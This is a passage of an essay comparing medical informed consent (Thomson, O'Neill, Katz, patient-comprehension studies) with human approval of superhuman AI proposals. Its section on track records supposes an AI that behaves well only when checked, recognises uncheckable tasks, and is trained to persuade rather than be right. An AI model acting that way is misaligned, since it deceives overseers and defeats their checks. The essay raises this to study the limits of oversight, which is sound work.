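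Some public decisions resemble the early-morning case. Changes to traffic rules affect how many people die in accidents, but hardly anyone knows whether she will be among them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that nobody expects each citizen to consent to such changes. A superhuman AI could make agreement harder to reach in these cases if it could forecast who would be harmed. Suppose it could predict which villages would lose the fish that eat mosquito larvae. Once it disclosed the forecast, those villagers would be in the same position as the man working alone at noon, and they would probably refuse. Keeping the forecast secret might preserve the agreement, but it would hide a material fact from them.

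A democratic vote does not need everyone to agree. Thomson argues that governments can change people's rights only if those people have had a voice in the process, and she thinks it natural to call that voice a form of consent. But a resident who voted against the mosquitoes has not given up any claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the tacit consent some philosophers attribute to citizens would not be enough for most medical studies. It adds that people cannot take back a vote, while a patient can withdraw from treatment. Democracy gives the losing side a fair procedure and a chance to reverse the decision later, but that chance is worth much less when the decision is to make a species extinct.

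Majorities also cannot authorise everything. Thomson imagines a legislature that bans black and white people from walking hand in hand because many voters find it offensive. She is inclined to think that black and white people would still have the moral right to walk hand in hand, since a legislature can take away a right only by acting permissibly. By the same reasoning, a vote could not authorise an AI to test a dangerous drug on an unwilling minority. A legislature's authority also normally ends at the border, but mosquitoes and changes in bread prices spread across borders.

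A more modest substitute is to give affected people a right to object. They would hear about the proposal in advance, and a reviewer independent of the AI and its approver would consider their objections and could change or stop the plan. The reviewer could use Thomson's account to sort the objections. If her neighbour knows that she hates plastic garden ornaments and lines his path with pink flamingos anyway, he insults her but infringes no claim of hers. A resident who simply dislikes the idea of engineered insects has a complaint of that kind, but a resident whose food supply is at risk has a much stronger one.

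Thomson also thinks that even someone with a good enough reason to infringe a claim should ask permission first if there is time, and may owe compensation afterwards. An objection can therefore lead to a safer plan or a payment even when it does not stop the action. This fits well with democratic authorisation, because a legislature can set the rules under which people object. But people can object only to effects they know about. A patient who is awake knows whose body the surgeon wants to cut, while the villagers who depend on the fish may not know that the decision concerns them, and the only reliable forecast might come from the AI that made the proposal.

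## The case that patients are protected by trustworthy doctors more than by consent

If villagers could learn of a threat to their fish only from the AI that proposed the plan, they would have to decide whether to believe it. Patients are often in a similar position, since most of what they know about an operation comes from the surgeon who proposes it. The philosopher Onora O'Neill argues that consent protects patients against certain specific abuses but cannot replace trust. Because patients still have to rely on their doctors, their protection depends heavily on whether those doctors are trustworthy.

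### Consent to a description

People consent to an action as someone has described it to them. O'Neill, in *Some limits of informed consent*, illustrates this with Alder Hey, an English hospital that removed organs from children who had died. Some parents had agreed to the removal of tissue but objected that they had never agreed to the removal of organs. Organs are made of tissue, so the hospital could say that the permission covered both. O'Neill thinks the parents were logically right. If A entails B but a person does not see the connection, she can consent to A without consenting to B. The same is true if A causes B. A patient who agrees to take a drug has not agreed to a side effect she has never heard of, even if her doctor knows about it.

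Doctors therefore cannot assume that a signature covers everything that follows from the words above it. Adding more words does not solve this, because any description can be expanded endlessly and a patient can take in only so much. In *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics* (2007), Manson and O'Neill conclude that consent can never be fully specific or fully explicit, and that more specific consent is not always better. According to a review titled *Neil C. Manson and Onora O'Neill* (2008), they think official standards have become so demanding that doctors and researchers must choose between paralysis and "systematic hypocrisy".

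Approval prompts for AI agents have the same weakness. Suppose a programmer approves a command described as "Run the test suite", and one of the tests wipes a customer database. On O'Neill's account, the programmer approved running the tests but not wiping the database. Showing her the exact command helps only if she knows what the tests contain. As the capability gap widens, an action is likely to involve more things that the approver would not connect with its description, and her consent does not cover them.

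### What consent can still do

Many bioethicists value consent because it respects patients' autonomy. In *Autonomy and Trust in Bioethics*, O'Neill (2002) doubts this justification, partly because consent procedures protect timid and conventional choices just as much as independent ones. She also takes up a complaint from sociologists of medicine that professionals decide which treatments to offer, and the patient can only say yes or go without.

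O'Neill's own, simpler defence of consent is that it gives patients reasonable assurance that nobody is deceiving or coercing them. This works only if a patient can get more information whenever she wants it and can change her mind. A doctor might start with a short, accurate explanation and have leaflets and longer discussions available. A patient who stops asking has then judged for herself that she knows enough. O'Neill grants that withdrawal has limits, because a surgeon cannot put back a removed appendix, and that refusing surgery can harm someone who needs it.

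On Manson and O'Neill's account, which is close to Thomson's, a patient who consents to surgery waives the usual prohibition on cutting her open. She waives much more for open-heart surgery than for a pulse check, so Manson and O'Neill want the consent procedure to vary with what she is waiving. Consenting to surgery does not release the surgeon from the duty to be honest.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that if consent exists to prevent abuse, a doctor might seem to owe the patient only honest and accessible information, which is too little. Suppose a doctor gives an excellent explanation and then notices that the patient has misunderstood a crucial risk. The doctor should try again, even though nobody has deceived or coerced the patient. Manson and O'Neill have a possible answer, because they criticise the idea that a doctor pours information into a patient. Good communication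 has to suit the listener, so a doctor who can see that the explanation failed has not finished explaining. *Is respect for autonomy defensible?* accepts O'Neill's criticism of the usual appeal to autonomy but finds her more modest account of consent inadequate.

### Doctors who asked for trust and stayed silent

The strongest evidence against relying on doctors' good character comes from the period when patients had little else to protect them. Jay Katz, a doctor and law professor, traced this history back to Hippocrates, who advised doctors to conceal most things from the patient. In *Medical Ethics* (1803), which shaped later codes in England and the United States, Thomas Percival mentioned conversation with patients only when discussing gloomy prognoses. He recommended telling the patient's friends, and the patient only "if absolutely necessary". The American Medical Association repeated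 this advice almost word for word in 1847, 1903 and 1912. Katz and Holder call informed consent "a creature of law and not a medical prescription".

In *The Silent World of Doctor and Patient*, Katz (1984) described doctors who expected patients to trust them but did not trust patients to make sensible decisions. Johnson's review of the book summarizes Katz's explanation. For most of history, doctors had few effective treatments, and much of their success may have come from the placebo effect. A doctor's confidence was part of the cure, and admitting uncertainty would have undermined it. Better treatments removed this excuse for hiding uncertainty, but the habit survived. Katz thought doctors abandon patients when they go silent at the limits of medical knowledge. He wanted doctors to talk to patients, admit what they did not know and respect the decisions that followed.

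O'Neill does not want to return to the old relationship, in which, according to its critics, patients trusted doctors much as small children trust their parents, because they had no alternative and could not tell a good doctor from a bad one. But Katz's history makes it harder to treat trustworthy doctors as a substitute for consent. Many of the doctors who kept silent meant well, as Spence and McLellan did. Courts had to make doctors disclose risks, and disclosure gave patients some of the evidence they needed to decide whom to trust.

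### Whether doctors should seek consent to preserve trust

Another argument linking trust and consent is that doctors should obtain consent because patients would otherwise stop trusting them. People who distrust doctors may stay away, ignore advice or refuse to take part in research. O'Neill herself wrote that consent can make "a distinctive contribution to the restoration of trust". Eyal (2012), in *Using informed consent to save trust*, sets out a simple version of this argument and looks for cases where it gives the wrong answer.

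In one of them, a patient has refused a drug that would probably help him. A nurse could slip it into his drip while he sleeps. The drug leaves no trace, and nobody outside the medical team would know. Public trust would not suffer, yet giving him the drug would still be wrong. One reply is that somebody will occasionally discover such an act, and people will then suspect that it happens everywhere. Eyal answers that if the risk of discovery were always a decisive reason not to cheat, a rational egoist who benefits from being trusted would never do it. In fact, the risk is sometimes low enough that the egoist can expect to benefit from cheating.

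Seeking consent can also reduce trust. In interviews about medical research, African-American participants said they thought consent forms existed to protect hospitals and doctors from legal responsibility. Full disclosure of a researcher's financial interests may worry people more than it reassures them. And a doctor who honours a misguided refusal only to preserve other people's trust in doctors seems to sacrifice her current patient for the benefit of future ones.

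Eyal's cases show that preserving trust cannot be the whole reason for requiring consent. They are a weaker objection to O'Neill's main argument because, on O'Neill's account, it is wrong for the nurse to override the patient's refusal and hide this from him, whether or not he finds out.

In *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, O'Neill recommends trusting the trustworthy and refusing to trust anyone else, rather than simply trusting more. Her example of misplaced trust is the people who handed their savings to the fraudster Bernard Madoff. Thomas, in a review of *Autonomy and Trust in Bioethics*, emphasises that too little trust is also harmful. What people say about trust is a poor guide to whether they trust too much or too little. O'Neill observes that many people who report mistrust continue to use the services they complain about. After an official report on Alder Hey, a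 poll still found that the British public trusted doctors more than any other group.

### Asking permission for something that should not be on offer

A consent procedure can shift responsibility for a failed treatment onto the patient who agreed to it. Spector-Bagdady and London (2025), in *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine*, warn that hospitals could use consent this way when they adopt AI. In one of their examples, a patient can choose whether to talk to a mental health chatbot before a therapy appointment, so it makes sense to ask for her consent. In another, a program scans medical records and warns staff about patients at high risk of sepsis. That program is part of how the hospital works, and usually neither patient nor doctor can opt out of it.

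In both cases, the hospital first needs good evidence that the system is safe, effective and fair. A reasonable patient would want to know if a diagnostic tool had no evidence behind it. But if a doctor has credible reason to think the tool is faulty, she cannot make it acceptable to use by telling the patient and getting his signature. Hospitals do not ask each patient how sterile the operating room should be, and Spector-Bagdady and London think the minimum standard for AI should not depend on patients' preferences either.

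The same reasoning applies to a company that sells an unreliable agent and relies on an approval button to catch its mistakes. If users cannot recognise the mistakes, the button mainly lets the company blame them. Approval can still give a programmer a real choice between two sound designs, just as consent can give a patient a real choice between two sound treatments, but somebody must first establish that the options are sound.

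### What it takes to trust an AI adviser well

O'Neill's standard for trust is specific to the task. REF's *O'Neill 1*, a case study of her research's influence, quotes her advice to look for evidence of "competence, honesty and reliability in the relevant matters". A good heart surgeon may give bad advice about pensions, and an AI that writes excellent software may be wrong about drug doses.

Suppose an AI proposes a new way to schedule a hospital's operations. Managers could judge its competence partly by how well its earlier schedules worked in similar hospitals. They could test its honesty by comparing its reports with independent records, especially embarrassing ones, and judge its reliability by how it handled unusual weeks as well as ordinary ones. They would also need to understand the evidence themselves, because otherwise they would only be trusting whoever summarised it.

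Eyal suggests that patients may be safe without reading every detail, as long as they can easily get a full account and start an investigation. The threat of severe penalties would then deter doctors from abusing patients. This is a promising model for approvers who have no time to read everything, but it works only if investigators can understand what the adviser did and penalties can deter the adviser. Lawsuits can deter a company that makes AI systems, but it is less clear what would deter the AI itself.

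*Empowering Patient Autonomy* (Allen, Levy and Wilkinson, 2025) proposes letting patients question a language model about their treatment between two conversations with a doctor. The model would report each patient's concerns and apparent misunderstandings to the doctor, who would discuss them with the patient before confirming consent. Record and Miller argue that responsible users of sophisticated technology must actively check it, which seems to rule out trusting it automatically. Allen and colleagues reply that people trust their own memories by default and still notice when one seems wrong. Experienced users could similarly learn to notice when a language model's answer seems wrong, and patients could compare its answers with what their doctor says.

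That is plausible when there is a doctor to compare it with. People often notice a false memory because it conflicts with other things they remember. An approver who relies on a superhuman AI for nearly everything she knows about a subject has much less knowledge that could conflict with an error, so a wrong answer may feel the same to her as a right one.

### Whether people can trust an AI or only rely on it

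Philosophers disagree about what trust is. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* describes theories that differ on how trust relates to reliance, obligation and monitoring. A common view is that trusting someone involves more than relying on them. Someone who relies on an alarm clock is annoyed when it fails, but a friend who promised to wake her and didn't bother has let her down, because he knew she was counting on him and should have treated that as a reason to act.

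Anyone who holds this view and thinks that AI systems cannot respond to people's dependence in the right way will conclude that people can rely on AI but cannot trust it. They may add that calling an AI trustworthy draws attention away from its developers, who can let people down. Someone could resist this conclusion by saying that trust is mainly a willingness to depend on something without checking it, in which case people can trust a climbing rope, their memories or an AI. Someone could also accept the demanding definition and argue that a sufficiently advanced AI might meet it.

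For an approver, much of this dispute is about words. She needs evidence that an AI is competent and reliable whichever side is right, and its false statements can mislead her whether or not philosophers call them lies. But whether the AI cares about the people it affects does matter in practice. A doctor who cares about a patient has a reason to treat the patient well in situations that nobody foresaw and nobody will inspect. If an AI has no such reason, or if nobody can tell whether it has one, the approver has to rely much more on its record.

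### Why a good record may not carry over

An AI can earn a track record only on tasks where somebody can eventually tell whether it did well. Some medical outcomes are obvious, such as Salgo's paralysis, which his doctors knew about by the next morning. But when a patient recovers after treatment, neither she nor her doctor can see what would have happened without it. If Katz was right about the placebo effect, this misled people for centuries, because patients felt better and doctors earned a reputation for remedies that did little by themselves.

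The gap could be larger for AI because of how developers train it. When an AI writes a program, developers can run it and reward the AI if the program works. When the AI recommends an economic policy whose effects will take thirty years to appear, they may have to reward the recommendation that experts find most convincing. That could teach the AI to be persuasive without teaching it to be right. Its excellent record in programming would then be weak evidence that its economic advice is good. Its record in economics might look good too, because it would leave out any mistakes that people couldn't detect.

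In Eyal's example, a nurse who follows the rules only to keep the public's trust has no reason to follow them on the night when nobody will find out. An AI that behaved well only because people were checking might likewise behave differently on tasks they could not check, and a very capable AI might be good at recognizing those tasks. Whether any current system behaves well only because it is checked is an empirical question, but a record consisting entirely of checked tasks cannot rule it out.

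The record still has some value. A doctor whose diagnoses are usually right when a laboratory can confirm them is probably also better than average when it cannot, because both kinds of case require many of the same skills. Testers could also give an AI problems that seem uncheckable but whose answers they secretly know, or record its long-range forecasts and wait to see whether they come true. Secret tests work only if the AI cannot recognise them, and long-range forecasts take a long time to check. Both methods also assume that the tested cases resemble the one that matters. A health official deciding whether to wipe out a species of mosquito may have no earlier case that is similar enough.

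## The case that people cannot meaningfully approve what a superhuman AI does

An official deciding about the mosquitoes could ask an ecologist to explain the plan, but a sufficiently capable AI might propose something no ecologist could follow. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Vincent Conitzer, who studies AI at Carnegie Mellon and Oxford, argues that a superintelligent AI, one far better than people at everything, would probably have options no human could have imagined. If so, people could not give it sensible instructions about those options, let alone give informed consent to them.

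### Ants giving orders to humans

Conitzer cannot give a direct example, because any option he described would be one that a human had thought of. Instead, he imagines that ants have somehow got humans to serve them, and writes seven short memoirs in the voices of those humans. He assumes that any arrangement the ants choose can be made to work, and asks whether the ants would be satisfied with the result by their own standards.

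In the first memoir, the humans build bridges for the ant colonies and spear anteaters. They have never studied disease, so when the ants start dying in large numbers, they don't know what to do. In the second, the humans have more freedom and find killing anteaters deeply satisfying, so they breed anteaters on enormous farms, release them beside the colonies, and kill them. The ants could not have ruled this out in advance, because they cannot understand what an anteater farm is.

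In the next three memoirs, the humans may study the world but are limited in how they use what they learn. They discover that a fungus is killing the ants. Humans who may only give advice can tell the ants where food and predators are, but cannot explain infection. Humans who may act only in ways that ants recognise can steer an infected ant away from its colony. They may not develop an antifungal, because it is too far beyond what ants understand, and many colonies collapse.

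Demski's household robot would face the same problem. It acts only when its owner understands the consequences, so it would have to withhold the cure if she could not understand it.

Conitzer then loosens the restrictions. In the sixth memoir, the humans may do anything except alter the ants' way of life. They fill other planets with laboratories devoted to protecting the ants on Earth, but cannot take ants there if that would mean changing the design of an ant hill, even if the ants might have liked to go.

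In the last memoir, the humans try to do what the ants would want if they understood what humans understand. A Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences has given up asking the ants and interprets their behaviour instead. It decides that they would probably like some ants to travel at near light speed, so that those ants age slowly and can watch other colonies develop. The Council's members disagree about this. Conitzer doubts that the question has an answer, since an ant that could understand the choice would no longer be much like an ant. If the Council instead maximised the ants' pleasure, it would be following its own view of what is good for them.

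Families and doctors also have to guess what patients would want when patients cannot speak for themselves. But a daughter deciding for her unconscious father can remember what he said about similar choices, and a doctor can explain the options to her. The Council cannot rely on what ants think about space travel, because ants have no opinion about it.

### Who else understands the operation

A patient who agrees to a laminectomy does not understand it as well as a surgeon does, but many other people do. Another surgeon can tell her whether her surgeon's advice is sensible. If she is injured and sues, doctors can explain to a jury which dangers her surgeon should have mentioned. With enough years of training, she could have learned to do the operation herself.

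The law of disclosure depends on people who can identify the risks independently of whoever must disclose them. If only the AI could identify the risks of its proposal, a court could order it to disclose them all but could not tell whether it had.

An approver needs to know how far the adviser is ahead of the best independent experts, as well as how far the adviser is ahead of the approver. A patient with no scientific education may be much further behind her surgeon than a panel of leading economists would be behind a slightly superhuman AI. But she is better protected in one respect, because other people can fill in what she does not know, while the economists have nobody to ask.

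### How approval can move the blame

An approver who cannot judge a proposal can still take the blame for it. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares such people to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology's reputation, because the blame falls on the nearest human operator.

One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks a newspaper headline blamed the accident mainly on human error. The public learned only later that the managers had known about a clogged pipe for weeks and kept the reactor running.

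In 2018 a self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its software failed to recognise her, and a braking system that would probably have stopped the car was switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The local police chief soon said that Uber was probably not at fault, but did not rule out charges against the safety driver.

Blame does not always fall on the operator. In the 1980s a software error caused the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, to give several patients massive overdoses while displaying to the technician that it had delivered no dose. Newspapers blamed the computer. Elish notes that the technician could not have known about the fault, and that investigators had already traced it to the manufacturer when the story became public. Operators seem to be blamed most when it looks as if they could have prevented the harm, and an approval button makes it look that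 way whether or not the person pressing it could have known better.

Elish writes about public blame rather than legal liability, and none of these machines was beyond human understanding. For example, a better gauge might have helped the operators at Three Mile Island. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, comes closer to showing that the task itself may be unreasonable. He examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents about the human role in decisions made with algorithms, such as whether to jail a defendant before trial. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some emphasise that officials keep their discretion, and a few require "meaningful" human input.

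Green found little evidence that people can do what these rules require of them. Police in London who used live facial recognition thought its matches were correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overrule algorithms that predict which defendants are safe to release, but they tend to do so by detaining people the algorithm rated safe. There are exceptions, such as child welfare staff in Pennsylvania who caught many of their algorithm's errors. Still, Green thinks it is unreasonable for governments to adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to notice when it is wrong.

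Green also argues that the rules make bad systems look acceptable. In *Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a program that estimates the risk that a defendant will be arrested again, as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the program. Green replies that the program is useless unless it is allowed to change sentences, in which case it needs to be good enough to do so.

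The rules can also protect the people who chose the system. Detroit police arrested a man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The police chief blamed the investigators, although he had said the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time.

Most of the algorithms Green discusses are crude compared with a superhuman AI, and some of the failures came from officials' prejudices rather than a capability gap. But if officials cannot reliably catch a weak system's mistakes, they seem unlikely to do better with a stronger one, even before approval fatigue sets in.

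Green proposes moving the decision to an earlier stage. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify it in writing, show evidence that any human oversight works, and win public approval. This would suit an AI that makes thousands of similar predictions, because officials can compare the predictions with what happened. It would help less with a single proposal unlike anything the AI has suggested before.

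### Whether people are really like ants

Conitzer accepts that the ants may be the wrong comparison for the AI that people build. AI might not get very far ahead of people, and might understand every subject about as well as a talented person could understand one after a lifetime of study. People could then still contribute to its decisions, with a lot of effort and help. Ants cannot learn about infection however hard they try, but a government could give twenty scientists a year to work through an AI's proposal.

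He doubts that progress will happen to stop near the human level. He finds it more plausible that people can keep learning, with help from language, culture and AI, but does not see how anyone could be confident that they will eventually be able to understand everything important. Physicists still lack a good intuition for quantum theory a century after developing it. But they can test its predictions and build things with it, so people may be able to judge some proposals without fully understanding why they work.

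Conitzer thinks AI is more likely to far exceed people in some abilities but not in others. It might be faster, for example, or better at engineering, but still understand the world less well than a person in some ways. Such an AI could be dangerous, and in one of his examples it rapidly deploys an organism that kills everyone. But human experts could still contribute to reviewing its plans. An AI that designed an excellent bridge might overlook that local people would refuse to pay a toll, and an official could notice that without understanding the engineering.

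### When checking is easier than finding

Green says that judging a prediction is harder than making one. In mathematics, judging an answer is often easier than finding it. In July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra. The counterexample came from work with Anthropic's AI model Claude Fable. Monash Lens' *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'* points out that the whole formula fits in one social media post.

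The conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another by adding and multiplying. From such a map, mathematicians can calculate a quantity called the Jacobian determinant. If it is not zero at some point, the map can be reversed close to that point. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the whole map can be reversed, so two different inputs never give the same output. The counterexample turns three numbers into three others:

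F(x, y, z) = ( (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy), y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy), 2x − 3x²y − x³z )

Tao (2026) explains in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that two short calculations are enough to check the counterexample. One shows that the Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere. The other shows that the inputs (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all give the output (−1/4, 0, 0). For example, the last of the three formulas gives 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0 for the second input.

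Finding the map was much harder. In a typical map of this size, the determinant could have up to 1,329 coefficients besides the constant, and for this map all of them have to cancel out. Tao thought a brute-force search would be highly unlikely to find such a map.

Nobody had to trust Fable to accept the result. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) confirmed it with the proof-checking program Isabelle, and other people had published checks in Lean, a similar program, on the day of the announcement. Such checks are possible because mathematicians agree on the rules and a proof contains everything needed to check it. Even if a proof is too long for anyone to read, a program can check each step, and people need only understand the statement it proves.

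Suppose an AI recommends a new pension system and predicts that it will reduce poverty over thirty years. Officials can check its arithmetic and look up the figures it used, but they cannot check how workers will respond or whether the AI has left out an important effect. Even after thirty years, they cannot observe what would have happened under the old system. They also have no precise statement to give to a proof checker, because "this policy will do no serious harm" depends on what counts as harm and on every way the policy might cause it.

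Green's example of a judge is more like the pension case. She gets a risk score but no short calculation that would show whether it is right, so she has to make her own prediction and compare it with the score.

Experiments can make some proposals easier to check. If an AI designed a drug that no chemist understood, doctors could give it to some patients and not others and compare the results. This puts people in a much better position than Conitzer's ants, which could not have run a trial of the antifungal. But somebody has to approve the first trial, and no small trial can show everything that would happen if a government wiped out a species across a region. A better explanation from the AI might help, but its forecast would still be unproven.

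### Limiting AI, or leaving decisions to it

Someone who thinks that people cannot approve actions they do not understand might conclude that AI should not become too much more capable than people. Newton (2026), in *Does intelligence need a hard cap?*, described a growing push for such limits at a conference in Berkeley that October. In November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, argued in the company's *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they want AI companies to agree on the limits and to have safeguards in place before each increase in capability.

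Altman expects the limits to rise as safety measures and human abilities improve. In a short commentary, *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) complained that this amounts to no limits at all. That worry is fair if the companies decide for themselves when their safeguards are good enough.

It is also hard to measure how far ahead of people an AI is. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Each company would promise not to pass a set perplexity limit until it could understand and monitor its AI well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that perplexity does not depend on the second stage of training, in which models learn skills such as solving science problems and writing code. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity,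 open weight models improve 52%*, estimated that among models anyone can download, those with the same perplexity still improved about half as fast as the best ones. If the same is true of the leading companies' models, which Ivanov says is far from certain, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. An approver might then find a capped AI's proposals harder to follow every year.

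A limit that worked might also keep people from ever getting some cures that only a more capable AI could find. Conitzer grants that they could reasonably accept that, as long as they admit what they are giving up.

The opposite conclusion is that people should let a well-intentioned AI decide. For Conitzer, the appeal of that conclusion depends partly on whether moral realism is true, meaning that some things are right or wrong regardless of anyone's opinion. If it is true, a superintelligent AI would be more likely than people to discover moral facts, and it might also be inclined to act on them. If moral realism is false, the AI would have no such facts to guide it when people's instructions did not cover a situation. Altman and Brockman reject handing over control, which Altman called a "terrible idea" in an interview reported in EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as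 AI Capabilities Advance* (2026).

Even if moral realism is true, people might not like what the AI discovers. Conitzer imagines it learning that the right thing to do is to let humanity gradually die out and fill the universe with a society of lizards. The AI might also discover that people have a right to refuse its help, as C could refuse dialysis, even when it is correct about what is good for them. It would then have to ask permission, at least before doing anything to a person's body.

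People would also have to decide whether to hand over control in the first place. They could understand that decision better than an ant could understand an antifungal, since they already know what it is like to put someone else in charge. But they would need good evidence that the AI meant well, and if they were wrong, they might not be able to reverse the decision.

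## How much patients understand of what they consent to

Conitzer's doubts about human approval are based on what people could understand. In medicine, researchers can test understanding by asking patients about the treatment they agreed to. Many patients answer poorly, even though any competent doctor could have given them the answers.

### Surgery and anaesthesia

*Informed consent: how much and what do patients understand?* (Falagas, Korbila and colleagues, 2009) reviewed research published between 1961 and 2006. Patients had an adequate overall understanding of their surgery in 6 of the 21 studies that measured it, and an adequate understanding of the risks in 5 of 14. These are counts of studies, so they don't measure the share of patients who understood.

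In *Limitations of informed consent in routine clinical practice*, Bär, Bock and colleagues (2025) surveyed patients at a hospital in Leipzig, Germany, after they had discussed a coming operation with an anaesthetist. These consultations typically lasted about 16 minutes. The researchers asked them to name the type of anaesthetic, at least one risk the doctor had explained, and the alternatives they had discussed. Of the 366 patients in the comparison, 197 got at least one of these wrong. Those 197 tended to be older and less educated than the others, but their consultations had been about as long.

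That is a strict test, because a patient who forgot only the alternatives would fail it. More worryingly, the anaesthetists believed that 95.3 per cent of the patients who got everything right had understood, and they believed the same of 94.4 per cent of the others. Their opinion was almost useless for telling the two groups apart. Demski's robot would have to be confident that its owner understood before it acted, but these doctors, most of them fairly junior, had that confidence about nearly every patient.

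Patients also understand some facts much better than others. *Knowledge and associated factors of patients toward informed consent* describes an Ethiopian survey of 298 women who had obstetric or gynaecological surgery. Almost all (94 per cent) knew why they were having the operation, but only about half knew what type of operation it was, and 70.5 per cent did not know the risks of the anaesthetic. Nine had read the consent form. In *Informed Consent Prior to Coronary Angiography in a Real World Scenario*, patients having their heart arteries X-rayed remembered minor complications better than life-threatening ones, which *Canterbury* required doctors to disclose even when the chance of death was very small.

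### Clinical trials

People who join a clinical trial have more to understand than people having an ordinary operation, because a computer may choose their treatment at random and they may get a placebo. Studies of what trial participants understand are therefore a poor guide to what surgical patients know.

*The reality of informed consent* (Pietrzykowski and Smilowska, 2021) found 14 trial studies that tested participants with a published questionnaire. The results varied widely. In one group of Americans considering an HIV vaccine trial, 96 per cent understood randomisation, compared with 10 per cent of participants in rheumatology trials in Argentina. In a malaria vaccine trial in Mali, only 7 per cent understood the possible side effects. In the same trial, 85 per cent of urban participants knew that taking part was voluntary, but only 21 per cent of rural participants did.

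An earlier pooled analysis of 103 studies found better results on average. It estimated that 67.0 per cent of participants understood the risks, although only 54.9 per cent could name one. It also found no improvement over thirty years.

Pietrzykowski and Smilowska suspect that ordinary patients understand even less than trial participants, because doctors usually explain trials more carefully. That is plausible, but they had little research on ordinary treatment to check it against, and there is also more to misunderstand in a trial.

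### Mistaken beliefs about what a treatment can do

A patient who forgets what kind of anaesthetic she will have may still have made a sensible decision, but this is harder to say of a patient who misunderstands what the treatment is for.

A stent, a small mesh tube that holds open a narrowed artery in the heart, can save someone who is having a heart attack. But for patients with stable angina, which is chest pain that comes on predictably, trials have shown that stents relieve the pain without preventing heart attacks or lengthening life (*Symptoms, coronary artery disease and percutaneous coronary intervention*). Rothberg and colleagues (2010) surveyed 153 patients at one American hospital who had agreed to an examination of their arteries and, if necessary, a stent (*Patients' and cardiologists' perceptions of the benefits of percutaneous coronary intervention*). Of these patients, 88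 per cent believed a stent would reduce their risk of a heart attack, and nearly three quarters thought they would probably have a heart attack within five years without a stent. According to NEJM's *Patients Still Overestimate Benefits of Elective PCI* (2010), 82 per cent also thought a stent would make a fatal heart attack less likely.

By contrast, 63 per cent of their cardiologists, given descriptions of hypothetical patients, said that a stent would only relieve symptoms. The survey was small, but *Refining a brief decision aid in stable CAD* cites a study of 1,650 patients with a similar result. In that study, 83 per cent of patients expected a stent to help them live longer as well as feel better, while their cardiologists did not expect it to prolong their lives.

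Cancer patients can be wrong about whether their treatment could cure them. *Patients' Expectations about Effects of Chemotherapy for Advanced Cancer* (Weeks, Catalano and colleagues, 2012) studied 1,193 Americans who had chosen chemotherapy for lung or bowel cancer that had already spread. Chemotherapy can extend such patients' lives by weeks or months and may ease their symptoms, but it does not cure them. Interviewers asked the patients how likely they had thought a cure was after talking to their doctors. The correct answer was "not at all likely", but 69 per cent of those with lung cancer and 81 per cent of those with bowel cancer gave another answer.

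Patients who rated their doctor's communication most highly were more likely to be wrong. Weeks and colleagues suggest that patients see doctors who are more optimistic as better communicators. The researchers did not record the consultations, so they could not tell whether the doctors had been vague or the patients had not accepted what they heard. Some patients may also have known the truth but given a hopeful answer to a stranger on the telephone.

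How many patients appear to misunderstand their treatment depends partly on who asks and how. Weeks and colleagues counted the answers "a little likely" and "don't know" as wrong. Most earlier studies asked whether the aim of treatment was cure or relief, often at specialist cancer centres, and found that only a minority of patients expected a cure. A small later study, *Patients and family caregivers report high treatment expectations during palliative chemotherapy*, found that 21 per cent did. But *Clinicians' and Advanced Cancer Patients' Estimates of Treatment Efficacy and Toxicity*, a Spanish study at several hospitals, found that 74 per cent of patients with advanced cancer had an inaccurate idea of whether treatment could cure them.

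Even the lower figures matter, because the mistake can change the patient's decision. Weeks and colleagues cite research in which cancer patients would accept a toxic treatment for a 1 per cent chance of cure, but not for a substantially longer life with no chance of cure. Under *Montgomery*, the patient weighs the risks of treatment against its benefits, and she has the wrong information if she is weighing months of nausea against a cure that nobody can offer.

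### What the questionnaires measure

Nearly all of these studies test what patients remember. In the 14 trial studies, researchers questioned participants at times ranging from before they consented to five years afterwards. Someone can understand a risk, accept it and then forget it. According to *The patient and clinician experience of informed consent for surgery*, a review of interview studies, patients cared about understanding their condition and options but did not say that remembering the details of consent was important to them.

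How much patients remember of what they consented to also depends on their circumstances. *The influence of process and patient factors on the recall of consent* compared 50 patients who had emergency surgery for a broken hip with 50 who had a planned hip replacement. All the planned patients could describe their operation and its possible risks. In the emergency group, 37 described the wrong operation and 26 remembered nothing about risks. The emergency patients were mentally competent, but they were about thirteen years older on average.

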